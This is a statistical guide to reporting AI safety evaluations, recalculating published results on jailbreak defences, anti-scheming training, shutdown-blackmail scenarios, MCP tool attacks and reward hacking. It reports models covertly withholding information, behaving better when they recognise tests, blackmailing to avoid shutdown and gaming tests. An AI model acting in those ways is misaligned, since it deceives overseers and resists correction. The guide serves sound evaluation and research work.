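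If the five models are the whole population, only the test results are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the mean reduction of 9.2 points runs from 7.5 to 10.9. If they are a random sample of a larger population, the interval runs from −3.4 to 21.8. A team that hand-picked its models can defend the narrow interval as a statement about those five. The wide interval accounts for the small number of models but not for how the team chose them.

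## How published conclusions change with the summary chosen

The summaries differ widely in the five-model example, but not always as much in published results. A claim that an intervention works will often hold under any summary, while claims about which models it helps most, or by how much, are more likely to change. In the tables below, a dagger (†) marks columns recalculated from published figures. In the text, relative reductions, odds ratios and averages across models are also recalculated unless the sentence credits them to a study.

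### A gain that every summary shows

*TrustMI* (2026) presents a setting, α, that raises or lowers a model's trust in its users. The model is unchanged when α is zero, and attacks succeed less often on all six models at −2, the lowest value tested.

| Model | Unsafe rate | Absolute reduction† | Relative reduction† | Odds ratio† |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 33.6% → 7.1% | 26.5 points | 79% | 0.15 |
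| Qwen 3.5 9B | 14.3% → 1.1% | 13.2 points | 92% | 0.07 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11.4% → 2.2% | 9.2 points | 81% | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.0% → 1.6% | 4.4 points | 73% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% → 0.3% | 1.9 points | 86% | 0.13 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.9% → 0.1% | 0.8 points | 89% | 0.11 |

The reduction in the average rate is 82%, the mean relative reduction is 83%, the median is 84% and the geometric mean gives 85%. These four summaries are close because the relative reduction is similar for every model, so the weight given to each model hardly affects the result.

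The mean absolute reduction, 9.3 points, still poorly represents the reduction for any one model, since individual reductions range from 0.8 to 26.5 points. The data fit a constant relative reduction and a constant odds ratio about equally well, as expected when most baselines are low. The safety gain also came with lower utility on at least one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, whose utility score under attack fell from 25.4% to 17.7%.

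*AURA-Eval* (2026) has a similarly robust result on 20 models, although it compares two kinds of scenario rather than testing an intervention. It finds that agents act unsafely less often when there is a safe way to do what the user asked. For frontier models, the unsafe rate was 26.8% to 40.0% without a safe path and 5.4% to 7.4% with one. The rate was lower with a safe path in all 20 models, and every 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The direction of the result therefore doesn't depend on how the models are weighted, or on whether the summary is an absolute reduction, a relative reduction or an odds ratio.

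### Which model gains most

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) concludes that its training method, ABS-Align, consistently makes models more robust. Earlier research had found that a model's refusals depend on a small set of neurons, which an attacker with access to the weights can switch off. ABS-Align gradually switches off those neurons during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without them, and restores them at the end. The table shows the average success rate of ten attacks that reword harmful requests, with 440 prompts per attack.

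| Model | Unsafe rate | Absolute reduction† | Relative reduction† | Odds ratio† |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.58% → 13.24% | 28.3 points | 68% | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.34% → 17.79% | 30.6 points | 63% | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.07% → 33.02% | 20.1 points | 38% | 0.44 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 68.75% → 27.20% | 41.6 points | 60% | 0.17 |

Under every measure, the method helps all four models and helps Llama-3.2-3B least. But Qwen gains most in points and in odds, while in relative terms Gemma gains most and Qwen comes third. A developer trying to learn what kind of model suits the method could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same table.

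The ranking of the top three by relative reduction is also uncertain. If the training seed moved Gemma's final rate by two percentage points, as was typical in the experiment by Chang and colleagues, Gemma's relative reduction would be 63% or 73%, depending on the direction of the change. At 63%, it would be level with Llama-3-8B.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko use percentages in two senses. In their abstract, they say the method cuts success rates "by up to 90%" for some attacks. This is a relative reduction, and it is slightly understated, because the score for the NeuroStrike attack on Llama-3-8B fell from 0.84 to 0.03, or by 96%. When discussing individual rewording attacks, they say that success rates fell by approximately 20–60%. This range probably refers to percentage points, because the falls for the five attacks in their main table were 12.5 to 55.7 points, or 35% to 86% in relative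 terms.

The choice of measure doesn't affect how two defences on the same model compare, because both start from the same baseline. The one with the lower final rate has the larger absolute reduction, the larger relative reduction and the lower odds ratio. On Llama-3-8B, a rival method, Circuit Breaker, brought the average for the rewording attacks down to 16.06%, slightly below ABS-Align's 17.79%. But it reduced the NeuroStrike score only from 0.84 to 0.79. Which defence is better therefore depends on how much weight each attack gets.

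### Whether base models improve most

*SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) concludes that its method helps unaligned base models most. A base model has only learned to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests and usually to decline harmful ones. SEDATE monitors neurons that respond to aggressive text. When their activity passes a threshold, it dampens them and steers the model's internal state towards harmless text. If that fails for several consecutive steps, it replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.

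The evidence includes two base models whose unsafe rates in English fell by more than 50 percentage points. However, the table of unsafe rates gives the changes but not the baselines, so a reader can't calculate relative reductions or odds ratios. A reader can still use the changes to work out which baselines would reverse the conclusion. The instruction-tuned version has the larger relative reduction if its baseline divided by the base version's baseline is less than its fall divided by the base version's fall.

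| Family | Average fall, base† | Average fall, instruction-tuned† | Instruction-tuned version gains more in relative terms if its baseline is below† |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.0 points | 3.7 points | 10% of the base version's |
| Mistral | 48.3 points | 29.7 points | 61% of the base version's |
| Qwen | 24.1 points | 3.8 points | 16% of the base version's |

These averages cover seven languages. If the base Llama model started at 60%, for example, its relative reduction would be 62%. The instruction-tuned version would have a larger relative reduction if it started below 6%. This is quite possible, since Basu and colleagues attribute the pattern to instruction-tuned models already declining many harmful requests.

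It is harder for the instruction-tuned models to match the base models on the odds ratio. For a given fall in percentage points, the odds ratio is closest to 1 when the starting and final rates are equally far from 50%. The base Llama model's rate fell by 37 points. A fall from 68.5% to 31.5% gives an odds ratio of 0.21, so the model's odds ratio is at most 0.21 whatever its baseline. The instruction-tuned Llama's rate fell by 3.7 points, so its baseline would have to be below about 4.7%, or close to 100%, to give an odds ratio that low.

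Even in points, the pattern has an exception across families. The instruction-tuned Mistral model improved by 29.7 points, more than the base Qwen model.

A second test in the same study gives a different order. Basu and colleagues had a language model compare SEDATE's answers with those from a prompt asking the model to be responsible. In all three families, the judge rated SEDATE's answer better or equal more often for the instruction-tuned version than for the base version: 84% against 82% for Llama, 96% against 90% for Mistral and 90% against 70% for Qwen. If only outright wins count, the base version leads for Llama and Mistral but trails for Qwen, by 57% to 73%. Yet Basu and colleagues say that base models improved most on this test as well. The test measures SEDATE's advantage over a safety prompt, so it doesn't contradict the falls in the unsafe rate, but it gives little support to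 a general claim that base models improve most.

### A thirtyfold reduction

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a study with the evaluator Apollo Research, reports that training cut *covert actions* about 30-fold. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting. Across 26 evaluations, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%.

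| o3's rate after training | Absolute reduction† | Relative reduction† | Factor† |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12.8 points | 98.5% | 65 |
| 0.4% (published) | 12.6 points | 96.9% | 33 |
| 0.8% | 12.2 points | 93.8% | 16 |

If o3 had misbehaved in 0.8% of tests instead of 0.4%, the factor would have halved, but the absolute reduction would have shrunk by only 0.4 percentage points. A published rate of 0.4% could be anything from 0.35% to 0.45% before rounding, which gives factors from 37 down to 29. If the judge caught all the covert runs but wrongly flagged 0.2% of honest ones, the true factor would be about 64.

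The claim that training greatly reduced covert actions in these tests doesn't depend on such details. But the factor of 30 is too rough to show that the training worked better on o3 than on o4-mini, whose factor could be anywhere from about 25 to 35 because of rounding.

A more serious caveat from OpenAI is that models may behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from a model's chain of thought, and decreased when they inserted it. The anti-scheming training also made the models more aware of being tested. Suppose the trained o3 recognised nine tests in ten and never misbehaved in those. Its overall rate of 0.4% would then mean a rate of 4% in the tests it didn't recognise, a roughly threefold reduction from the original 13%.

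On conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, the same training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. That is a factor of only 2.2, but the 17.2-point drop is larger than either model's on the scheming tests. OpenAI warns that the realistic-conversation and scheming-test results are not directly comparable because the methods differ. The training looks far less effective in realistic conversations than on the scheming tests if only the factors are reported, but more effective if only the point reductions are.

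### Which models respond to a safety instruction

The forum post *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* tested small models in a scenario where a model facing shutdown could blackmail an executive. A safety instruction cut the blackmail rate from 28% to 15% for Gemma 3 12B (a 46% relative reduction) and from 18% to 8% for Ministral 8B (a 56% relative reduction). Because Anthropic had found a reduction of about 61% in frontier models, the post concludes that the instruction "works at the same strength regardless of model scale".

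That conclusion depends on using relative reductions. If a frontier model's rate started at 90% and fell by 61% in relative terms, the drop would be 55 percentage points, compared with 13 for Gemma and 10 for Ministral. Its odds ratio would be 0.06, compared with 0.45 and 0.40. The two small models' results are also imprecise. If each rate came from 100 runs, the 95% interval for Gemma's relative reduction would run from 6% to 69%, so the true reduction could be far from Anthropic's 61%.

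The sequel, *From 8B to Frontier*, covers 22 models with 100 runs per condition, and its results contradict the idea of a constant effect. It sorts models into types by how they react to instructions. "Responsive" models include Gemma and Ministral, while "resistant" models blackmail at high rates whatever the instructions.

| Model | Type | Blackmail rate | Absolute reduction† | Relative reduction† | Odds ratio† |
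|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Responsive | 91% → 9% | 82 points | 90% | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Responsive | 95% → 10% | 85 points | 89% | 0.01 |
| Ministral 8B | Responsive | 18% → 8% | 10 points | 56% | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Responsive | 28% → 15% | 13 points | 46% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Partly resistant | 99% → 64% | 35 points | 35% | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Resistant | 94% → 73% | 21 points | 22% | 0.17 |
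| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Resistant | 99% → 85% | 14 points | 14% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Resistant | 72% → 74% | −2 points | −3% | 1.11 |

Of the three measures, only the relative reduction separates the types perfectly, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 improve more than Gemma and Ministral in both points and odds. Only DeepSeek Chat shows no benefit under any measure.

Gemini's odds ratio is low partly because its baseline blackmail rate was close to 100%. It refrained from blackmail once in 100 runs without the instruction and 15 times with it. If it had refrained three times without the instruction, its odds ratio would be 0.18 instead of 0.06, which is still lower than Gemma's. So the instruction seems to affect Gemini. But for someone deciding whether to use the model, the 85% blackmail rate that remains with the instruction matters more, and "resistant" is a fair description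 of that result.

The post also says that safety instructions work dramatically on V4 Pro when the harm is leaking secrets, but barely when it is blackmail. Leaking fell from 54% to 12%, a relative reduction of 78%, compared with 35% for blackmail. The gap between the two harms is smaller in percentage points, with a drop of 42 for leaking and 35 for blackmail. The odds ratio is 0.12 for leaking and 0.02 for blackmail, so by that measure the instructions reduced blackmail more.

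Five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic blackmailed in at most 1% of runs under every condition. Including them in an average would change some summaries far more than others. For the six models in the table with baselines above 70%, the mean rate falls from 92% to 52.5%, a reduction of 39 points, or 43% in relative terms. Adding the five models would shrink the reduction to about 21 points, but the relative reduction would still be 43%. The average of each model's own relative reduction would be undefined because some of the baselines are zero.

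### An average that hides opposite effects

Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-SafetyBench*, conclude that a safety prompt offers only limited protection to agents that use outside tools and can make some less safe. They tested 13 models on 245 attacks that exploit the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools. The prompt told models to refuse harmful requests and to stop if they noticed suspicious behaviour. The average attack success rate fell from 39.88% to 38.65%, a change that was not statistically significant (p = 0.29).

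The choice between points, percentages and odds makes little difference to this result. The reduction is 1.22 points, or 3% in relative terms, and the odds ratio is 0.95. All the baselines lie between 30% and 48%, so none is close enough to zero to distort a ratio. But there are large differences between models and between types of attack that can't be seen in the average.

Seven models improved, by between 0.81 points (GPT-4o) and 8.98 points (o4-mini), and six got worse, by up to 5.30 points (Kimi-K2). One of those six, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had its rate rise by 0.01 points. A single case changes the rate by 0.41 points, so this rise is almost certainly a rounding error, and the count should be seven better, five worse and one unchanged.

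Zong and colleagues ran each task three times, but every baseline they report is a whole number of cases out of 245, so they seem to have merged each task's three runs into one verdict. How they did so affects what the rate means. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), another test of agents, avoids the ambiguity by publishing, for each model, both the share of tasks with at least one unsafe run and the average share of unsafe runs within a task.

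Noise could explain much of the spread between models. The published p-value and effect size imply that the 13 changes have a standard deviation of about 4.0 points. If the arms were independent, sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The arms used the same cases, so the noise was probably smaller, and its size depends on how often a verdict changes when the same test is repeated.

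| Verdicts that change between identical tests | Standard deviation from noise† | Share of the observed variance† |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 points | 26% |
| 20% | 2.9 points | 52% |
| 39% | 4.0 points | 100% |

If 20% of verdicts change, o4-mini's improvement is about three standard deviations from zero, so it is probably real. Kimi-K2's increase is about as large as the biggest increase we would expect by chance among 13 models. The 95% interval for the average effect runs from a 3.6-point reduction to a 1.2-point increase, so a large average benefit is unlikely on this mix of attacks.

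Zong and colleagues also note that seven of the nine proprietary models improved, while all four open-source models got worse. If the six models that got worse had been chosen at random from the 13, they would have included all four open-source models only 2% of the time. This is suggestive, but 13 models can be divided into two groups in many ways, and some of those divisions will show a clear split by chance.

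The differences between types of attack are larger. Zong and colleagues publish each model's baseline for all 20 types, and readers can work out the number of cases of each type from those percentages. For example, every rate for credential theft is a multiple of one ninth, which implies nine cases. The 20 counts add up to exactly 245, so readers can recover the rates with the prompt from the published changes.

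| Type of attack | Cases† | Unsafe rate† | Published change | Relative change† |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code execution | 10 | 26.2% → 4.6% | −21.5 points | −82% |
| Credential theft | 9 | 41.9% → 20.5% | −21.4 points | −51% |
| Remote access control | 10 | 13.1% → 2.3% | −10.8 points | −82% |
| Function overlapping | 23 | 50.2% → 59.5% | +9.4 points | +19% |
| Preference manipulation | 22 | 47.6% → 54.9% | +7.3 points | +15% |
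| Excessive privileges misuse | 1 | 61.5% → 84.6% | +23.1 points | +38% |
| The other 14 types | 170 | 39.6% → 38.6% | −1.1 points† | −3% |

The first three types openly ask an agent to do something dangerous, and together their success rate fell from 26.5% to 8.8%, a relative reduction of 67%. All 11 models that were initially vulnerable to malicious code execution improved, as did all eight that were initially vulnerable to remote access control. These two gains would therefore hold under any reasonable weighting of the models.

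In function overlapping, a malicious tool has almost the same name as a trusted one. In preference manipulation, a tool's description praises the tool so that the agent will choose it. The combined success rate of these attacks rose from 48.9% to 57.3%. Because they account for 45 of the 245 cases and the openly dangerous types for only 29, they cancel most of the prompt's benefit in the average. If the two groups had equal numbers of cases, the unsafe rate would fall by 4.7 points.

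A developer mainly worried about malicious users could reasonably adopt this prompt, but one whose agents pick tools from unknown suppliers should be wary of it. The evidence for individual types is also weaker than it appears from the p-values, because Zong and colleagues tested 20 types. A strict correction for this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025. Malicious code execution passes (p = 0.0016), credential theft narrowly fails (0.0027) and remote access control fails (0.0093).

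The largest increase in the table, for excessive privileges misuse, comes from a single test case on which three models changed from safe to unsafe. Zong and colleagues correctly describe it as not significant. They also call identity spoofing a "universal vulnerability" because it succeeded against all 13 models, but that type also has only one test case, which weakens the finding.

A prompt can have a statistically significant effect that is still too small to make it worth using. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested a prompt about valid methods on seven agents that could cheat on machine-learning tasks. The prompt reduced cheating by 6.21 percentage points (95% interval 2.95 to 9.54, p = 0.001), yet the study concludes that such prompting is not a reliable remedy. The agents cheated in 57.1% of judgements overall, so if the two conditions were equally common, the rate fell from about 60% to 54%,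 a relative reduction of about 10%. Both studies reach a similar verdict on prompts, although the other study's change was too small to detect, while *BAITBENCH* found a clear reduction that left most of the cheating in place.

An average can also hide which models still fail. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested ways to stop eight models from gaming their tests, with 45 runs per model in each condition. A written policy left a pooled rate of 9.7%. A combined intervention did better and, according to the study, eliminated the behaviour in six models, with most of the remaining failures in two Gemini models. If each Gemini model failed in 20% of runs and the others never did, the pooled rate would be only 5%. "Eliminated" is also too strong for the other six, because a model with no failures in 45 runs could still have a true rate as high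 as 6%.

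## Writing the report and checking someone else's

Readers could recalculate most of the results in the previous section because the researchers published each model's rate with and without the intervention. When a study gave only the changes, readers couldn't calculate the relative reductions. A team can prevent this and many of the other problems described so far by settling a few choices before running any tests and publishing a few extra numbers afterward.

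### Before the first run

Suppose the intervention in the five-model example is an extra instruction, and the team wants to know how much harm it would prevent if people used the five models equally. The team could write down these choices in advance:

| Choice | In the five-model example |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The fall in the average unsafe rate over models A to E, with equal weights and one attempt per case |
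| Cases | 500 attacks per model in each arm, drawn separately from one pool |
| Primary measure | The fall in percentage points, with the relative reduction beside it |
| Exclusions | No model, whatever its baseline; a case only if the model returns no answer in three tries |
| Repeats | One answer per case; for a training method, also the number of training runs per model |
| Judge | One named version, with people checking every flagged answer from models below 5% |
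| Side effects | Refusals of 500 harmless requests per arm, with a rise of up to 3 points acceptable |
| Tests | One for the average, and a corrected set for the five separate models |

The five headlines in the first section ranged from 17% to 50%, so a team that chose its summary after seeing the results could pick from very different figures. Medical researchers have made this kind of choice. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to medicine's main reporting standard for randomised trials, cites evidence that published outcomes often differ from the registered ones, frequently in favour of statistically significant results.

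Exclusion rules can also change a result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 68.8% of novices with language models completed a cell-culture task, against 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The researchers had registered a different main outcome, completing three core tasks, which 5.2% managed with language models and 6.6% without. They reported that result first and labelled a later estimate of a 1.4-fold benefit as post hoc. A team that thinks of a better analysis partway through a study can do the same.

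### After the last run

The team then publishes, in this order:

1. The number of unsafe answers and the number of cases for every model in each arm, including zeros, with the number of lost cases and the reasons. If both arms used the same cases, the team adds how many verdicts changed in each direction.
2. Each model's absolute and relative change, with 95% intervals.
3. The primary summary, with a sentence on why it fits the question.
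4. The variation between models, with a prediction interval if the claim extends to new ones.
5. The result under the other common summaries.
6. The same figures for side effects.

For the fifth item, the CONSORT guide relays three questions to ask about any alternative analysis: whether it addresses the same question as the main one, whether it could give a different result, and which result the researchers would believe if the two differed. Scoring with a second judge addresses the same question as scoring with the first, so a disagreement between the judges weakens the finding. The median relative reduction and the average rate address different questions, so they can differ without either being wrong.

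### What medical standards ask for

For every yes-or-no outcome, CONSORT recommends reporting the result in each group and both the absolute and the relative effect, with intervals. Its example table compares death or oxygen dependence in two groups of patients: 429 of 1,344 (31.9%) against 514 of 1,346 (38.2%), a risk ratio of 0.84 (0.75 to 0.93) and a risk difference of −6.3 points (−9.9 to −2.7). *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the standard, explains that both are useful because relative effects tend to carry over better to groups with other baselines, but on their own can make an effect on a rare outcome look too important. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* (Hall, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviews have found only 8% to 20% of trials follow CONSORT's advice to report both.

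GRADE, a system for rating and presenting medical evidence, adds the baseline. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes tables with at most seven outcomes, both good and bad. In one example, compression stockings on long flights had a risk ratio of 0.10 for symptomless blood clots. The table converts this into a fall from 10 to 1 per 1,000 for low-risk passengers and from 20 to 2 per 1,000 for high-risk ones. It also includes a row for deaths, although none of the 2,821 passengers died.

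Research on readers supports giving both measures, though it doesn't show that absolute figures solve the problem. Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011) reviewed 35 studies in Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*. Readers judged the same benefit to be larger, by 0.41 standard deviations, when they saw it as a relative reduction rather than an absolute one, and found it more persuasive, by 0.66. They understood these two formats about equally well, and both better than the "number needed to treat" (here, the number of cases per unsafe answer prevented, which would be 5 for model A and 100 for model D). A safety report can therefore leave that number out.

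*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* tested visitors to the BBC's news website, who read about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Those who saw only the relative risk made far larger errors when estimating the absolute risks, and 97% of them were wrong. Their median estimates were still close to correct, which the researchers attribute mainly to individual errors cancelling out.

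Professionals make such mistakes even when they have the baseline. In *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) told 101 dentists that 4 in 100 untreated patients would lose several teeth, and that antibiotics would prevent 2 of those 4 cases. One group was given this effect as a 50% reduction, and many answered that 50 patients in 100 would benefit. The other group was told that 2 in 100 treated patients would still lose teeth, and many answered 98, crediting the treatment with everyone who kept their teeth. In the first group, 69% greatly overestimated the benefit, compared with 45% in the second. A safety report should therefore state the difference from the baseline. A reader who learns only that model D is 99% safe with the instruction could credit the instruction with all 99%, although D was 98% safe without it.

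These findings may not fully carry over to AI, because all of this research concerns health, and none of the studies in the Cochrane review measured actual decisions or included policy makers. But the dentists and doctors were affected despite their professional training, so AI developers probably would be too.

GRADE's calculation carries over less well, because it applies one relative effect to every baseline. Applying model A's risk ratio to model B would predict a fall from 40% to only 30%, but B's rate fell to 20%. Doctors need to assume a constant relative effect because they usually can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. An AI team can test every model both ways and publish the results.

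The CONSORT guide says that a large relative risk may matter little for public health when the outcome is rare. But if a model receives a million requests a day like those in the test, cutting its unsafe answers from 2% to 1% prevents 10,000 of them a day. *Core GRADE 6* asks for baselines from studies that represent the target population, and a set of deliberately hard attacks doesn't represent ordinary traffic.

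### The finished report for five models

The table below adds invented counts of refused harmless requests to the example. Every count is out of 500, and brackets hold 95% intervals.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Absolute reduction | Risk ratio | Harmless requests refused | Increase in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 → 300 | 20 points (14.5 to 25.5) | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.82) | 5 → 10 | 1 point (−0.5 to 2.5) |
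| B | 200 → 100 | 20 points (14.5 to 25.5) | 0.50 (0.41 to 0.61) | 10 → 20 | 2 points (−0.1 to 4.1) |
| C | 50 → 20 | 6 points (2.9 to 9.1) | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.66) | 15 → 25 | 2 points (−0.4 to 4.4) |
| D | 10 → 5 | 1 point (−0.5 to 2.5) | 0.50 (0.17 to 1.45) | 20 → 40 | 4 points (1.1 to 6.9) |
| E | 5 → 10 | −1 point (−2.5 to 0.5) | 2.00 (0.69 to 5.81) | 25 → 60 | 7 points (3.6 to 10.4) |
| **Average rate** | 26.6% → 17.4% | 9.2 points (7.5 to 10.9) | 0.65 (0.60 to 0.71) | 3.0% → 6.2% | 3.2 points (2.1 to 4.3) |

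Under the table, the team names the judge and gives the number of answers per case. It also reports the relative reduction, which is 17% by the mean, 32% by the geometric mean and 50% by the median. Finally, it gives the prediction interval for a new model, which runs from a 77% reduction to a 62% increase.

A two-panel figure would suit these data. The left panel has one line per model, running from its unsafe rate without the instruction to its rate with it. The lines for A and B fall steeply, while those for D and E lie almost flat along the bottom. The right panel is a *forest plot*, with one row per model, a dot for the risk ratio and a bar for its interval. Its scale is logarithmic, so a halving and a doubling are equally far from the vertical line at 1. A's bar is short and well to the left of that line, while the bars for D and E are long and cross it. The bottom two rows show the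 ratio of the average rates and the prediction interval.

The caption should say that the error bars are 95% intervals. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo finds that AI companies usually draw bars of one standard error either way, which cover the true value only about 68% of the time.

The abstract can state the result in two sentences:

> In five hand-picked models, the instruction lowered the average unsafe rate from 26.6% to 17.4% (9.2 points, 95% interval 7.5 to 10.9; a 35% relative reduction). The rate fell clearly in the three models that started at 10% or more, with no clear change in the two that started at 2% or less. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 3.0% to 6.2% on average, with the largest rise in the safest model.

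An enthusiast could write this from the same table:

> The instruction typically halved unsafe behaviour, with reductions of up to 60%. Unsafe rates fell in four of five models, and the models still answered 94% of harmless requests.

A critic could write this:

> The instruction doubled the unsafe rate of the safest model and more than doubled refusals of harmless requests. The mean relative reduction was only 17%, and the least safe model still misbehaved in 60% of cases.

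The enthusiast and the critic both report correct numbers. The enthusiast counts failures for safety but successes for helpfulness, which hides the doubling of refusals. The critic reports a difference of five answers for E as a relative change, and gives A's final rate but not its 20-point fall.

Such wording can change decisions. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well* asked general practitioners whether they would take a drug to prevent cardiovascular death. When told the drug would "reduce your risk" by 50%, 68% said yes. When told it would raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, the same two percentages as model D's safe rates, 18% said yes. The first group didn't know the baseline, so their answers reflect that missing information as well as the persuasive wording.

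### Testing many models at once

If an instruction does nothing and a team tests each model at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% with five independent models and 68% with 22. Holm's method keeps that chance at or below 5%. With five models, the team compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In the example, A, B and C pass easily (C has p = 0.0002, against a threshold of 0.017), while D and E, with p-values of about 0.3, do not. The primary summary needs no correction, because the team chose it in advance and tests it once.

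The correction limits what the team can claim about individual models, but it doesn't justify leaving any model out of the table. The CONSORT guide strongly discourages using any threshold to decide which harms to report. If a model gets worse, the team should publish the count even if chance could explain the change.

The guide also warns against concluding that a treatment works in one group but not in another because only one p-value is significant. B and D have the same risk ratio, for example, but only B's result is significant. To claim that the relative effect differs between two models, the team has to test the difference itself.

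### Costs and rare failures

A model that refuses every request has a perfect safety score. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, therefore argue that researchers should always measure safety together with refusals of harmless requests, which few papers on defences do thoroughly. They note that testing for these refusals takes little compute, since each request needs only one answer, while some attacks need hundreds of thousands of computations.

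The average rise of 3.2 points in the example covers very different trade-offs. Model A gave 100 fewer unsafe answers and 10 wrong refusals instead of 5. Model E gave 5 more unsafe answers and 35 more wrong refusals, so its developer has no reason to use the instruction. Even for Model A, the trade-off depends on how many requests are attacks. If one request in 100 is an attack, the instruction prevents 20 unsafe answers and causes 99 wrong refusals in every 10,000 requests. Readers can calculate this only if the report gives absolute changes, not just relative ones.

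The team had decided that a rise of up to 3 points was acceptable. A meets that limit because its whole interval lies below 3, and E exceeds it because its whole interval lies above 3. The data are inconclusive for B, C and D, and the team should say so instead of reporting "no significant increase" for B and C.

Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026) are careful in this way in *PresenceBench*. They work for the company that developed the method they tested, which gives a language model information about its user's focus, steadiness and readiness for complexity. The method made answers to single questions 22% to 47% cheaper, but they decline to call this an efficiency gain because they had not shown that the answers were still as correct.

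Their safety results show how to report rare failures. People rated 360 answers and found 13 failures, or 3.6% (exact 95% interval 1.9% to 6.1%).

| Model | Failures | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 of 90 | 3.9% to 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 90 | 0.7% to 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 of 90 | 0.3% to 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 90 | 0% to 4.0% |

Given its interval, GPT-5.6 Terra's zero failures do not prove that it is safe, and the interval overlaps with all the others. Six of 72 answers failed when the models also received instructions on how to adapt to the user's state, against 1 of 72 with no information about the user. "Six times as many safety failures" would be a true headline, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.7 to 49. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues give the difference as 6.9 points (−0.6 to 15.7), with p = 0.116, or 0.579 after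 Holm's correction. They call it a reason for further research and claim neither that the method is harmful nor that it is safe. Their table lists failures by model and by arm separately, but it would take the counts for each model in each arm to show whether the extra failures came mainly from DeepSeek.

### When full reporting costs too much

Some researchers will object that all this is too long for a paper and too expensive for a small laboratory. Beyer and colleagues want larger tests but acknowledge the expense. They note that tests of strong attacks already need a lot of computing, that larger datasets would shut out some academic groups, and that a small test can reveal a large effect. With only 50 cases per arm, model A's fall from 80% to 60% would have an interval from about 2 to 38 points, which suggests that the instruction helps but leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

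Most of the procedure needs no extra runs. A team can compute counts, intervals and alternative summaries from data it already has, and can put a long table in an appendix. The main expenses are repeated training runs and human labels. A team that can't afford them can still publish, as long as it limits its claim to the trained models it tested and the judge it used.

A minimum version has four parts:

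- a table or data file with the unsafe answers and total cases for every model and arm, and the same for harmless requests
- one summary in both points and relative terms, with an interval and a note on whether the team chose it in advance
- the number of models that got worse, and the largest increase
- the judge, the answers per case and the training runs per model

For five models, this takes one small table and about four sentences. It leaves out the prediction interval and the other summaries, but readers can calculate those from the counts.

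### Checking a result from an abstract and one table

*Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) can serve as practice in checking a report. The researchers asked 14 language models about cancer treatments. Some questions fitted the medical evidence, and others went against it, for example by praising an unproven therapy. Unsafe responses rose from 5.1% for the first kind of question to 14.4% for the second, with an odds ratio of 3.14. The checks used for an intervention also apply to this comparison between kinds of question.

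1. **Recover the baselines.** Dividing the absolute reduction by the relative reduction gives the baseline. An abstract that reports "9.2 points, or 35%" implies 9.2/0.35, or about 26%. If it gives only a relative reduction, the baseline could be anything. Kouzy and colleagues give both rates and the counts behind them, 32 of 628 and 93 of 644.
2. **Recompute both measures.** Their figures give a rise of 9.3 points and a risk ratio of 2.8, so their phrase "nearly tripling" is fair. If a paper gives a p-value and no interval, Higgins and colleagues show how to recover the standard error. A difference of 3 points with p = 0.008 corresponds to a z-score of 2.65, so the standard error is 3/2.65, or 1.1 points, and the interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.2.
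3. **Drop the most influential model.** Which one that is depends on the summary. In the five-model example, E has the most influence on the mean relative reduction, but A has the most on the fall in the average rate, which would be 49% without it instead of 35%. In the cancer study, one small model, Gemma 3 4B, gave 42 of the 125 unsafe responses. When Kouzy and colleagues allowed for similarity between responses from the same model, the interval for the odds ratio widened from 2.07–4.78 to 1.32–7.01. The effect survives, but its size is much less certain.
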